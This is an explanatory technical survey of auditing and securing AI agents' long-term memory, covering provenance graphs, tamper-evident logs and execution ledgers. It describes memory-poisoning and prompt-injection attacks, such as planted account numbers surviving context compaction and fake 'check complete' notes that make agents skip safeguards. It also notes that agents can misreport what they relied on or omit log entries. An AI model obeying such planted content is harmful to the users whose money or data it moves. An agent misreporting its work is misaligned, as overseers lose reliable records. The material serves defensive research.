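To tell the last two apart, the auditor reads the history up to the note's date, then the later messages. If the search might have missed the source, the note counts as "unresolved", and the auditor should report the number of unresolved notes.

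Asking a judge short factual questions about a claim produces more consistent labels than asking the judge to choose a label directly. Liu and Zhao asked whether a claim was clear enough to judge, whether any passages supported it, and whether any refuted it, then derived the label from the answers. When they reworded the instructions, 81–91% of these answers stayed the same, compared with 69–78% of labels chosen directly.

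A note can be "supported" even if the belief it records is false. If Alice says that her insurance covers floods, a note that she believes this is accurate even if she is wrong. But the agent may later treat her belief as evidence that she is covered. When *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added users' mistaken beliefs to the context before factual questions, one model's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

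Reading 300 histories takes a long time, so the company may want a model to do most of the judging. It should first have people label some of the same notes without seeing the model's answers. The raw rate of agreement can mislead here. If 4% of notes are wrong, a judge that approves everything will agree with a perfect human reader 96% of the time and find no errors at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

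κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge that approves everything, both rates are 96%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. Chen and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.71 to 0.80 between people and a model on 50 samples from their memory audit, and Kwon measured 0.75 on 50 compressed notes. Liu and Zhao report 96% raw agreement between human reviewers and their models' labels. This is more reassuring than 96% in the 4% example, because about a fifth of their notes were bad.

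Even a good judge's verdicts need checking when errors are rare. Suppose 12 of 300 notes are wrong and the judge mistakenly flags 4% of the other 288. Those roughly 12 false alarms double the apparent error rate. People should therefore read every flagged note and a random sample of the rest. They should also keep the judge's raw replies. In an early version of Kwon's experiment, the judge's reply was badly formatted whenever a note contained two signs of doubt, and the scoring program counted the doubt as lost. This bug roughly doubled the measured advantage of labelled fields.

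Now suppose the company finds 12 errors in its sample of 300, after people have confirmed them. The estimated error rate is 4%. A 95% Wilson interval, which works well for small percentages, has the limits

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.04, *n* = 300 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%. Among 5,000 notes, that means between 115 and 343 are wrong, with 200 as the best estimate. Checking the sample identified only 12 of them.

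If the company finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or up to 50 wrong notes, by the same formula as in the seeded-fact test (1 − 0.05^(1/300)). Rare kinds of error are especially easy to miss. In a pilot, Liu and Zhao made 102 judgements and required at least one to be "contradicted". In the main audit later, only about 0.7% of judgements were "contradicted", so the pilot had a 49% chance of finding none even if everything worked. A company that worries about one kind of note, such as permission to spend money, should draw a separate sample of those notes or read them all.

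### Notes that were never written

An auditor who reads only the stored notes can't find the ones that the agent failed to write. In tests by Chen and colleagues, agents kept 28–89% of the arrangements that users had fully accepted.

Missing notes can do as much harm as false ones. When Liu and Zhao gave three models questions that depended on a particular memory and then removed that memory, the failure rate rose by 92.8 to 99.5 percentage points. On a different set of questions, replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised it by 83.8 to 93.0 points. The researchers chose questions for which the memory was decisive, so these figures show how much harm an error can do in such cases but not how common those cases are.

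To find missing notes, the auditor has to start from the conversation history. She draws random passages from it, decides which contain something the agent should have kept, and looks for it in the store. This takes more judgement than checking a note, because people disagree about what is worth keeping, and Alice may have asked the agent not to save certain things.

The company should report both error rates together, since an agent can reduce its false notes just by writing fewer notes. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a note-checking tool that guards against this. When the tool scores a memory system, it reports the share of notes it flagged, the share it couldn't match to a source, and the share of sources for which the system stored nothing.

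### Checking before the agent saves a note

FACTWASH compares a new note with its source as soon as the note is written, while the source is still at hand and before any decision has relied on the note. It uses word lists to look for doubts, conditions, dates, negations and attributions that the note omits.

Word lists recognise negations more reliably than doubts or attributions. English has few ways of saying "not", and the tool recognised 94% of negations in text that Kwon had not used to build the list. It recognised only 66% of doubts and 49% of attributions, which people phrase in many more ways. On a smaller sample, asking a language model to spot them raised the share recognised from 62% to 79% for doubts and from 45% to 60% for attributions.

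Of 44 real notes, 20 were bad. The word lists caught 95% of the bad notes, but about one in four of their flags was a false alarm. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to compare each note with its source, raised no false alarms but caught only 30% of the bad notes. On notes with deliberately unusual wording, however, the model caught 92% and the lists 58%. The tool's main checks also can't detect anything the agent has added. In one labelled collection, 27 of the 29 bad notes contained something the source didn't establish. An optional model-based check caught 8 of those 27 and wrongly flagged 6 good notes.

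Liu and Zhao tested model judges that could see the wider history as well as a note's citations. Three open-weight models decided which of 391 notes to save. Of these notes, 78 were unsupported, and the models approved between 59% and 90% of them, depending on the model and the method. Seeing more history helped the models recognise sound notes. Gemma approved 58% of the sound notes with incomplete citations when it saw only the citations, and 96% when it also saw the wider history. But Gemma and Llama also approved more of the unsupported notes when they saw more history.

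A false combination of facts can look convincing when each part of it appears somewhere in the history. Liu and Zhao built 70 sets of examples to test this. When the relevant facts lay in different parts of the history, a Qwen model caught only 9–11% of the false combinations. When irrelevant text of the same length replaced those facts, the model's approval of false notes fell from 65–88% to 0–10%, so the length of the history wasn't the main problem. Sound notes often rest on evidence from several places, but false combinations are also hardest to reject when the evidence is spread out. The researchers call this the distributed-evidence paradox.

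Stricter checking can also make models reject sound notes. When the researchers asked the models to confirm four additional claims, all of them true, Gemma's approval of sound notes fell from 93% to 3%, while Qwen's barely changed. The three models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may do better.

Liu and Zhao's results for Qwen show how little such a check might achieve. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 notes, 200 of them unsupported. With its most detailed method, Qwen approved 77% of unsupported notes and 91% of sound ones. At those rates, the store would hold about 154 bad notes and 730 good ones. The share of bad notes would fall only from 20% to about 17.5%, and the agent would lose about 70 good notes.

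Telling the agent what not to save can be more effective than asking it to correct its notes afterwards. Mao and colleagues strongly instructed one model not to save the user's claim. Under Hermes-Agent, the share of runs in which it saved the claim fell from 22.8% to 14.2%, and later reliance on the claim fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. Asking the agent twice to correct its notes reduced later reliance almost as much, to 29.9%, but left about three quarters of the saved claims in the notes. If Alice asks for a correction, she should take a new export to see whether the agent made it.

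A check made when the agent writes a note can't detect later changes, such as Alice changing her lock in March or next week's consolidation dropping the word "probably". A later audit can find both, and can draw on human readers and a wider search, but by then the agent may have acted on the note. The audit also depends on the original messages, which the company may have deleted. The company can combine the two by holding back doubtful notes as the agent writes them, then auditing a sample after each consolidation. That sample should include some of the held-back notes, because otherwise nobody will notice if the check is holding back good ones.

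## Recording where each memory came from

Searching months of messages for the source of a note takes time, and an agent's own citations are often incomplete. If the software records each memory's source when saving it, Alice can look up where her profile entry came from and find whatever else the agent made from the same message.

### What to record

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, recommend storing each memory's source, time, writer, supporting evidence, confidence and any later updates, as well as how the agent transformed the evidence. Lin and colleagues also include who may currently see the entry. The table applies most of this to Alice's profile entry. It adds the version of the model that wrote the entry, so that if one version turns out to leave out doubts, the operator can find every note it wrote.

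| Field | Alice's profile entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Her message, sent through the app | Separates her words from outside text |
| Time | When she sent the message, and when the agent wrote the entry | Helps to tell an outdated note from a false one |
| Writer | The agent, with its model's name and version | Identifies other notes by the same writer |
| Parents | The daily summary, version 1 | Leads back to everything behind the entry |
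| Transformation | Summarised, then added to the profile | Shows where the wording could have changed |
| Permitted users | Alice only | Tells the search whom to exclude |
| Version | 2, replacing 1 | Lets an auditor compare the two |

Before showing someone a memory that combines several others, the software should check the permissions of everything that went into it. For example, a summary might draw on Alice's private messages as well as notes she shares with Ben, so the software should check both before showing it to him. The record of where a memory came from can keep a source's identification number after the source's text is deleted, so it doesn't have to preserve sensitive details such as a door code.

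Developers can use an existing vocabulary for this. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published a data model called PROV in 2013. It describes entities (such as a summary), the activities that produce them (the evening's summarising) and the agents responsible (the model). Its standard links let software record that the activity "used" Alice's message and "generated" the summary. But PROV has no link for one statement supporting or contradicting another, as Wang and colleagues point out. If Alice's message gave 74200 and the profile lists 72400, the record would still show that the entry derives from the message, but not that the two disagree.

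Some links are more reliable than others. Software can directly log which messages it gave the model, but a link that a second model infers afterwards may be wrong. Wang and colleagues rank the agent's own statement of what it relied on as the weakest evidence, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions.

### Building Alice's lineage graph

Suppose Alice sent her dentist's address and a shopping list on the same day as her door code. The software adds all three messages to the lineage graph as sources, with no parents. That evening, the agent writes its daily summary and the separate door-code fact, and the software adds both to the graph and links each to its parents. A week later, the software adds the profile entry and links it to the summary.

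Alice can follow the links backwards from the profile entry to see where it came from. She can also follow them forwards from the door-code message to find its descendants, meaning everything the agent derived from it, directly or through other memories.

Her findings depend on which items the software counts as parents. Ameur and colleagues compare two rules. The "sound" rule records everything in the model's context when it writes a memory, including new messages, earlier conversation and retrieved memories. The "attributed" rule records only the items that an attribution method selects. In their tests, this method selected the three items whose embeddings were closest to the new memory's.

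| New memory | Complete list of parents | Parents a selective method might choose |
|---|---|---|
| Daily summary | Dentist, door code, shopping list | Dentist, shopping list |
| Door-code fact | Dentist, door code, shopping list | Door code |
| Profile entry | Daily summary | Daily summary |

In this example, the summary is mostly about the dentist and the shopping, with half a sentence about the door code, and the selective method doesn't link the summary to the door code. If Alice asks what the agent made from her door-code message, the selective graph leads only to the fact, while the complete graph also leads to the summary and the profile entry. But the complete graph also records the unrelated dentist message as a source of the door-code fact.

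Ameur and colleagues measured this trade-off using 35 secrets they had planted in test conversations. Derived memories had an average of 24.8 parents under the complete rule and 3.0 under the selective one. When they erased the secrets and all their recorded descendants, the complete rule removed 526 items and the selective rule removed 56. After the selective erasure, the remaining memories still revealed the topics of three secrets, though not the secrets themselves. When a larger model wrote the memories, they revealed the topics of 13 of 71 secrets. Nothing leaked under the complete rule with either model.

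### What a complete list guarantees

If the software records everything the writer saw, as the complete rule requires, then anything a message influenced is among that message's descendants. Ameur and colleagues call this guarantee context confinement.

The proof starts from the fact that a model's output depends only on its context, its weights and the random choices it makes while generating text. It then goes through the memories that don't descend from Alice's door-code message, in the order the agent wrote them. The context for the first contained neither the message nor anything derived from it, so the message can't have affected that memory. The second could draw only on other sources and the first memory, so the message can't have affected it either. The same reasoning applies to each later memory.

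The guarantee has three limits:

- The model's weights may already contain the information, in which case the agent can write it down without seeing the message.
- Another source may repeat it. If the plumber texts back "74200 worked, thanks", his message enters the graph as a new source with no link to Alice's. The proof rules this out by assuming that sources are independent of one another.
- Copies may have left the system, like the one on the plumber's phone.

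The software also has to capture the whole context. For mem0, Ameur and colleagues needed about 140 lines of code to record each incoming message, each retrieved memory and the recent messages that mem0 gives its model. If a tool read memory files by a route that the software didn't record, their contents would influence new memories without being listed as parents.

### How an outside claim comes to look like the user's own

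Knowing where a memory came from matters most when the memory can lead to an action such as a payment. An agent should give Alice's instructions more authority than text from a web page, but rewriting them as memories can remove the difference between them.

This can happen within a single session. When a conversation nears the limit of the model's context, many agents replace its earlier part with a model-written summary, a step called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the software put the summary in the place reserved for the user's messages. The summary may combine the user's words with web pages and tool results, so a security tool that reads it there will treat all of it as the user's request.

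The researchers tested the consequences with Progent, a tool that sets what an agent may do based on the user's request. In one test, the user stated whom to pay, an attacker planted a notice with a different account number, and the user then asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent worked from the summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. It never allowed this payment when it worked from the user's own words. The models that wrote the summaries usually flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged an account number presented as ordinary information.

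Better summaries can't fully solve this problem. Consider any system that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it. If it accepts a value from a genuine record with probability *p*(genuine) and one from an attacker's record with probability *p*(forged), Fei and colleagues prove that

*p*(genuine) − *p*(forged) ≤ *d*

where *d* measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always distinguishable). If an attacker imitates a genuine bill perfectly, *d* is 0 and the system must accept both equally often.

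Their remedy is to keep the user's messages word for word. The software attaches an authentication code to each message when it arrives, and the security tool reads only these messages, while the agent still reads the summary. The software also checks that the list is complete and in order, so an attacker can't remove a message cancelling a payment. No attack succeeded in 40 test episodes. However, text that Alice pastes into her message counts as hers. If she asks the agent to "pay the bill in that email", the software also still has to establish who sent the bill.

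In long-term memory, the same loss of origin can take effect weeks later. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "laundering" and proposes that consolidation may preserve information but must never raise the authority of its source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways it can happen. The agent may rewrite a web page as its own note, a trusted tool may repeat an attacker's text, or an attacker may plant the same claim in several places so that independent sources seem to agree.

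### MemLineage

Suppose Alice's agent reads a web page claiming that her plumber has a new bank account, and saves the claim in a note. The agent's memory system should keep a record that the claim came from outside, even after the agent has rewritten the note several times. MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) is a memory system that uses a lineage graph to link each memory to the sources it was derived from. When a source is untrusted, the system also marks the memories derived from it as untrusted.

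Every writer, such as the user, the agent or a tool, signs its entries with its own private digital key. The signature covers the content, writer, time, trust level and parents, and hashes of the original data and the context. The software also adds each entry to a Merkle log, which makes later changes to the record detectable. When the agent retrieves an entry, the software checks the signature and discards the entry if the signature doesn't match. But a signature only identifies the writer, so if the agent summarises a malicious page, the summary still carries the agent's valid signature.

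MemLineage therefore also records how strongly each parent influenced a new memory, as a weight from 0 to 1. The simplest setting gives a weight of 1 to every item the agent retrieved, much like the complete rule. Another uses a second model to score each parent's influence.

Each memory also has a trust level, from 0 for fully trusted to 3 for outside content. A new memory takes the highest number, meaning the least trusted level, among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

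trust(new) = max { trust(*p*) : weight(*p*, new) > τ }

If the web page has level 3 and weight 0.8, Alice's message has level 0 and weight 0.9, and τ is 0.3, the note gets level 3. Later memories based on the note inherit its distrust level in the same way.

The agent can still use such a memory to answer questions. Before a sensitive action, such as sending money or running code, the software checks where the memories that supplied the action's details came from. If the plumber's account number came from the web page, the software can refuse the payment or ask Alice. It can also remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or replace the number with one from a trusted bill.

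Ouyang and Hou first tested the design with scripted attacks.

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry from an unknown writer | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Malicious entry under the agent's signature | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Outside text that the agent rewrites as its own note | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

This shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would stop a real attacker. The tests with live models were small. In one, the agent summarised an outside document in one session, and the document could lead it to send an email in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model sent it, though the true rate for GPT-5.3-Codex could still be as high as 16%.

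The researchers also ran six banking tasks from AgentDojo, a security benchmark, with an agent they had deliberately made gullible. All six attacks succeeded without a defence and none with MemLineage. The agent completed only two of its user's six tasks when the software simply refused the payments, but four when the software could substitute trusted details. The benchmark supplied those details, whereas a real service would need an authenticated source, such as the bank's own billing records.

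MemLineage did not block any of the four kinds of harmless use tested, including answering questions from an untrusted document. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, not counting any time a model took to score influence.

The protection works only if every link between the outside source and the final memory stays above the threshold. Suppose the scores for five successive rewrites are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22, each 30% lower than the last. With a threshold of 0.3, the memory is still distrusted after four rewrites but not after the fifth. MemLineage by default fully trusts a memory that has no parent above the threshold, so the web page's claim would then be trusted as much as Alice's own words. Raising the threshold makes this happen sooner. The falling scores came from a script, and Ouyang and Hou did not measure how quickly a real model's scores would fall.

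An attacker can exploit the same weakness. In further scripted tests, attacks succeeded when the record left out the untrusted parent or gave it a weight of only 0.2 alongside strong trusted parents. A stricter setting blocks any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parents. But if Alice had directly asked the agent to remember to send an email, that memory would have no parents either, and the software would block the email.

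### Tying authority to the origin

Louck's remedy is to decide what a memory may authorise by its authenticated origin, not by influence scores or a judgement of its text. The software labels each item with the channel it arrived through. Content from Alice or an approved tool can support an action, the agent's own notes can inform an answer, and outside content can't support any important action.

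These labels carry over to anything the agent produces from the content. If the agent writes a note containing the plumber's account number, the note is untrusted regardless of its wording. If the agent passes the number to a trusted tool and the tool returns it, that result is untrusted too. The number also gains no authority from appearing on ten web pages.

The agent can pay the new account only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or if Alice approves the payment. Two services that share an owner or rely on the same data count as one source. Alice's approval covers one payment of a specific amount to a specific account, so an attacker can't reuse it or change the payee afterwards.

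Louck described these rules in TLA+, a language precise enough for a program to check every state a system can reach. With three memory slots and at most two sessions, the program checked all 3,270 reachable states and found none in which an outside item triggered an important action without the required confirmation or approval. When Louck removed the origin labels, or let decisions depend on the text or on links that rewriting could break, the program found a sequence of steps leading to a violation.

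Results from a small model don't by themselves establish what happens in a larger system. Louck therefore had the program start from every state of the model that met a set of safety conditions, including states the system could never reach, and confirm that no single step broke those conditions. This is the inductive step of a proof that the system stays safe however long it runs. Louck argued by hand that the same reasoning holds for any number of memories and sessions, but a fully machine-checked proof remains to be done.

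The proof assumes that the origin labels are correct and that attackers can't break the cryptography or fake Alice's approval. The two confirming sources must also be independent. In tests where attackers controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. The software also has to identify which stored value the agent used, which is difficult if the agent pieces together an account number from several fragments. The rules stop untrusted memories from influencing the agent's important actions, but not its answers.

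Across eight models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 47% of the time against a defence modelled on MemLineage. None succeeded against Louck's system in 192 attempts by each of the three routes. The system still allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources had confirmed, and it asked the user to approve actions that lacked two such sources.

The 47% shouldn't count against every version of MemLineage, because Louck's comparison assumes that rewriting a page can break its link to the new note. MemLineage's simplest setting would keep the link, as long as the software detected the agent retrieving the page.

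### How many parents to record

Origin labels also depend on lineage. To mark the agent's note about the plumber as untrusted, the software needs a record that the web page was in the context when the agent wrote the note. If the software lists everything in the context, one web page makes every note from that step untrusted, even a note that only repeats Alice's door code. A selective list might leave out the page, and the software would then treat the plumber's new account as reliable.

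Complete lists also make Alice lose more memories when she deletes messages. If a memory is based on *f* messages, and she deletes a random share *p* of all messages along with everything derived from them, the memory's chance of surviving is about (1 − *p*)^*f*. When she deletes 1% of her messages, a memory based on 4 of them has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 180 has a 16% chance.

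Giving the model less to read at a time reduces the number of memories that a deletion removes. In the largest test by Ameur and colleagues, deleting 1% of turns removed 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions with earlier summaries in view, but only 3.8% when it wrote notes from four conversational turns at a time. The short passages also produced notes that led to better answers, and the selective rule no longer leaked any of the 71 secrets. But the model copied more of the secrets exactly (68, compared with 60), so finding the copies mattered more. A model that sees only four turns also can't combine facts from different weeks, so memories that do combine them will still have long lists of parents.

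Software that keeps complete lists of sources can block fewer actions by checking each detail of an action separately. Ouyang and Hou tested 13 actions that had both trusted and untrusted text in the context. Blocking an action whenever any untrusted text was present stopped all 13. Checking where each recipient, amount or file name came from let 9 go ahead, with trusted values replacing the attacker's where necessary, and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied.

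An operator should therefore log the complete list of parents, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later, and store any influence scores beside it. Deletion requests and permission checks should use the complete list, since missing a parent could lead to a secret being exposed or money being sent to a thief. The scores are more useful for investigating errors. If Alice's profile contains the wrong door code, an auditor can check the highest-scoring parents first and widen the search if they don't explain the mistake.

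## Making changes to the record detectable

A record of where a memory came from is of little use if the person who changes the memory can also change the record. Suppose Alice's agent has stored her plumber's account number and recorded her message as the source. An attacker who breaks into the provider's database, or a dishonest employee, could replace the number and then edit the audit log so that Alice appears to have supplied the new one.

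Cryptography can make edits to the log detectable, though it can't stop someone who controls the database from making them. To detect an edit, the checker needs something to compare the log with that the editor can't reach.

### Hashes, chains and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a standard method, turns any input into 32 bytes. A small change in the input gives a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "1" begins 6b86b273 and the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a. Nobody has found a practical way to make two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If Alice keeps the hash of a memory, she can hash the memory again a month later and compare the two hashes to find out whether the text has changed.

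A hash doesn't always hide the text, though. Someone who knows that an entry reads "Alice's door code is" followed by five digits can hash all 100,000 possibilities and see which one matches.

In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it.

| Record | Event | Hash it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice sends the plumber's account number | None |
| 2 | The agent includes the number in a summary | Hash of record 1 |
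| 3 | The agent adds the number to her profile | Hash of record 2 |

If an attacker changes record 1, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 2. He can correct record 2, but then record 2's own hash no longer matches the one stored in record 3. To hide the edit, he has to recalculate every later record. In *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format, Sharif (2026) puts the time at about 0.11 milliseconds per record, so rebuilding a chain of a million records would take about two minutes. Alice would notice only if she had kept a copy of the original final hash.

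Digital signatures make rebuilding harder. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Producing a valid signature for a record requires the private key, but anyone can check the signature with the public key. An attacker without the private key can still alter record 1 but can't produce a valid signature for the new version.

The provider has the private key, so its own staff could alter a record, rebuild the chain and sign everything again. At Sharif's estimate of about 2 milliseconds per signed record, doing this for a million records would take a little over half an hour.

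### Proving that an entry is in the log

To check an old record in a chain against the latest hash, Alice needs every record that came after it. Basic records in Sharif's format take up 500 to 800 bytes each, so a million would take up at least 500 megabytes. A Merkle tree lets her check one record with far less data. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes a widely copied version, designed for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. MemLineage's log follows the same design, although *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Stradling, 2021) has since replaced the original specification.

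The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. With four entries, the tree looks like this:

```
            root
           /    \
          p      q
         / \    / \
        a   b  c   d
```

Suppose Alice knows the root and wants to confirm that the third entry is in the log. The provider sends her two hashes, *d* and *p*. She hashes the entry to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *q*, and combines *p* with *q*. If the result equals the root, the log contains the entry exactly as she has it. She didn't need to see the other three entries, which may be private. (The software adds a different byte before hashing an entry than before hashing a pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.)

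Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes:

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

A similar proof shows that the provider has only added to the log. Suppose Alice saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has seven. The provider sends her one hash that covers entries five to seven. She combines it with her saved root, and the result will equal the new root only if the first four entries are unchanged. Laurie and colleagues show that such a proof needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of *n* entries, which is 21 for a million.

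### Why outsiders should keep copies

A provider could still keep two logs. Suppose the agent has paid a thief. To avoid compensating Alice, the provider might show her a log in which she supplied the thief's account number, while showing its auditor one in which the number came from an email. Both logs would have valid hashes and signatures. The provider could also rewrite a single log from the beginning and sign it again.

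Outsiders can expose both tricks by keeping copies of the tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries, the time and the provider's signature. If Alice and the auditor hold heads with the same number of entries but different roots, the provider has signed two versions of the log and can't deny it. If the numbers of entries differ, they can ask for proof that the longer log extends the shorter one. Laurie and colleagues call this exchange of tree heads gossiping and recommend it to everyone who checks a log. A head reveals the number of entries but not their contents, so Alice could safely leave copies with a friend.

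The copies protect only what was in the log when the outsider received them. If the provider sends out a head each midnight, someone can alter a noon entry at six in the evening without leaving a trace. A log of Alice's memories might also have only one or two observers, far fewer than public certificate logs have. Her phone could save each new head automatically, so the check doesn't depend on her remembering to do it.

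Certificate logs provide some evidence of how well outside monitoring works. In June 2021, Google and other observers noticed a fault in the Yeti2022 log. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, attributes the fault to one wrong bit in the hash of a single entry, when the log held about 65.6 million entries. The operator couldn't repair the log, because that would have required finding an entry that matched the faulty hash.

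That fault was probably a hardware error, and most log failures seem to have innocent causes. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025. Four involved inconsistent tree heads, but only one of the 23 resulted from a security breach. More than half came from two kinds of design mistake. A mismatch in an agent's log therefore calls for an investigation, but it doesn't prove that someone tampered with the log.

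### Authorising changes to a memory's ranking

An attacker can change an agent's behaviour without editing any text. If the store contains both the plumber's old and new account numbers, the attacker can make the search rank the wrong one higher. Some systems give each memory a weight that affects how readily the search returns it, and adjust the weight as the memory proves helpful or unhelpful. An auditor then needs to distinguish legitimate adjustments from an attacker's edits.

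Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, presents a system that requires a signature for every such adjustment. It calculates the new weight as

*w*(new) = *w*(old) × exp(0.2 × tanh(*S*))

where *S* is the number of helpful outcomes minus the number of unhelpful ones, and 0.2 is the default learning rate. If a memory has a weight of 1 and its first outcome is unhelpful, the weight falls to about 0.86. The system keeps all weights between 0.1 and 3, so no memory disappears from searches entirely.

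Only one system account, the "housekeeper", may change a memory's weight. For each change, it signs a statement that identifies the customer and the memory, gives the old and new weights, and includes the hash of the provenance record for the change. Before applying the change, the database checks the signature and confirms that the old weight is still current. An attacker can't reuse the signature for another memory or customer, because the signed statement identifies both. Each change links to the one before, so an auditor can follow the weight's history.

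MutMem stores a correction to a memory's text as a new version and keeps the old one. The only way to delete anything is to erase the entire store, which would be a problem if Alice asked the provider to forget one message.

In Saidi's tests, the database rejected direct edits, signatures copied from other memories or customers, and changes based on an out-of-date weight. Saidi then bypassed these controls and tampered with a change record, a signature, a current weight and the details of the signing key. The verification software detected all four. Across 20 measured changes, the median time was 4.9 milliseconds and the average storage was 966 bytes. At 1,000 changes a day, this would come to about five seconds and one megabyte a day. Saidi didn't time an unsigned version, so it isn't clear how much of the time the cryptography adds.

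In another test, Saidi added five malicious passages for each of 100 questions, and MutMem accepted, signed and kept all 500. A detector then gave each passage a signed label marking it as probably malicious. Without using these labels, the search returned malicious passages in the top five results for 94 questions, and the model answered 40% correctly. Using the labels kept all malicious passages out of the top five and raised accuracy to 65%, compared with about 70% without an attack. But Saidi had tuned the detector on the same 100 questions, so it might miss other attacks.

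MutMem also depends on outside copies. Saidi acknowledges that an attacker who replaced both the database and everything the verifier compares it with could present a consistent forgery. An attacker with a stolen housekeeper key could authorise changes until the operator revoked the key.

### Receipts for checks that actually ran

An agent sometimes relies on notes about its own work, such as a record that it has completed a safety check. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) study an attack that plants notes like "validation of this source is complete". The agent mistakes the note for its own and skips the check. If the attacker plants the note through a plug-in with permission to write memories, it will have a valid signature.

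Rahman and Kim's remedy is a separate ledger of the checks that actually ran. The only writer is the execution layer, the ordinary software that carries out the actions a model requests. Each time a check runs, this software adds an entry with the code

*m*ᵢ = HMAC(*k*, action ‖ subject ‖ step number ‖ *m*ᵢ₋₁)

HMAC is a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without the secret key *k*, and ‖ means joining items end to end. Each code is computed partly from the previous one, *m*ᵢ₋₁, which links the entries in a chain.

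Suppose Alice's agent must ask her before paying a new account, and an attacker plants the note "Alice has approved this account". When the agent proposes to pay without asking, the software verifies the ledger and searches it for her approval of that account. It finds none, so it asks her. Rewording the note wouldn't help the attacker, because the software doesn't read it.

The researchers tested this with three models and three tasks: adding a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase. They compared it with other defences, including a filter for suspicious wording and a detector for notes that look unusual. The table gives the results for GPT-4o when the attacker had reworded the notes to avoid the filter.

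| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate skips preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Wording filter | 99% | 67% |
| Unusual-note detector | 85% | 100% |
| Signed notes | 99% | 100% |
| Always repeating the check | 0% | 0% |
| Proof-of-Execution Memory | 0% | 100% |

A skip is legitimate if the check really had run, so the agent can save time by not repeating it. Always repeating the check is as secure as using the ledger, but the agent then has to ask Alice about the same account before every payment.

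Rahman and Kim found no successful attack in 300 trials with reworded notes on each model, which puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at 1.3%. Much of this follows from the design, since the software overrules any unsupported decision to skip a check, however persuasive the note. The attacks on the ledger itself are more informative. The researchers tried to forge an entry without the key, to use a genuine check of a different subject, and to describe the source as exempt from checking. All three attacks failed, but the first two succeeded against a simplified version that ignored the subject and didn't verify the chain.

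With 1,000 entries, looking up a check took 1.46 milliseconds, or 0.12% of the time one call to GPT-4o-mini took. Each entry took up about 200 bytes. The lookup rechecks the entire chain, so it took 150 milliseconds with 100,000 entries. The software could avoid rechecking everything by recording how much it had already verified. The researchers kept the ledger in the computer's memory and didn't measure the overhead of saving it to disk.

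The protection covers only the decisions that a developer has connected to the ledger. Entries never expire, so a check from last year would still count unless the developer set a time limit. The formula also doesn't include a check's result. If the software logged only that it had asked Alice, her refusal could later be mistaken for an approval, so a developer should record the answer too. Since the same key both creates and checks the codes, Alice couldn't verify the ledger without also being able to forge it. Outside audits would require digital signatures instead.

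*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a related design that does record results. For every tool call, the software creates a receipt containing the number of results and hashes of the input and output. It can then compare the agent's answer with the receipt and detect, for example, that the agent reported five emails when the search returned three.

### A proposed format for agents' logs

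Auditors would find logs easier to check if every provider used the same format. Sharif's draft proposes one with 12 required fields.

| Fields | What they record |
|---|---|
| Record ID, session ID, previous record's ID | The record's place in the log |
| Agent ID, agent version | Which agent acted |
| Time, phase | When the event happened, and whether the record dates from before, during or after the action |
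| Action type, action details | What the agent did |
| Outcome | Success, failure, timeout, denial or referral to a person |
| Trust level | How thoroughly others can verify the agent's identity |
| Previous record's hash | The link in the chain |

The last field follows the formula

previous hash(*N*) = SHA-256(JCS(record *N* − 1))

where JCS is a standard way of formatting a record so that every program produces exactly the same bytes. Optional fields include a signature, a timestamp from an outside service and the name of the model. The log stores hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the text itself.

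Sharif added the phase field in August 2026, after developers pointed out that the first version let a provider write a record after a payment and present it as evidence that a check had come first. For high-risk systems, the draft now requires a record of the authorisation before a payment and expects another of the result afterwards. It also recommends that agents with a verified identity leave the logging to a separate component with its own key, since an agent that writes its own log could leave things out.

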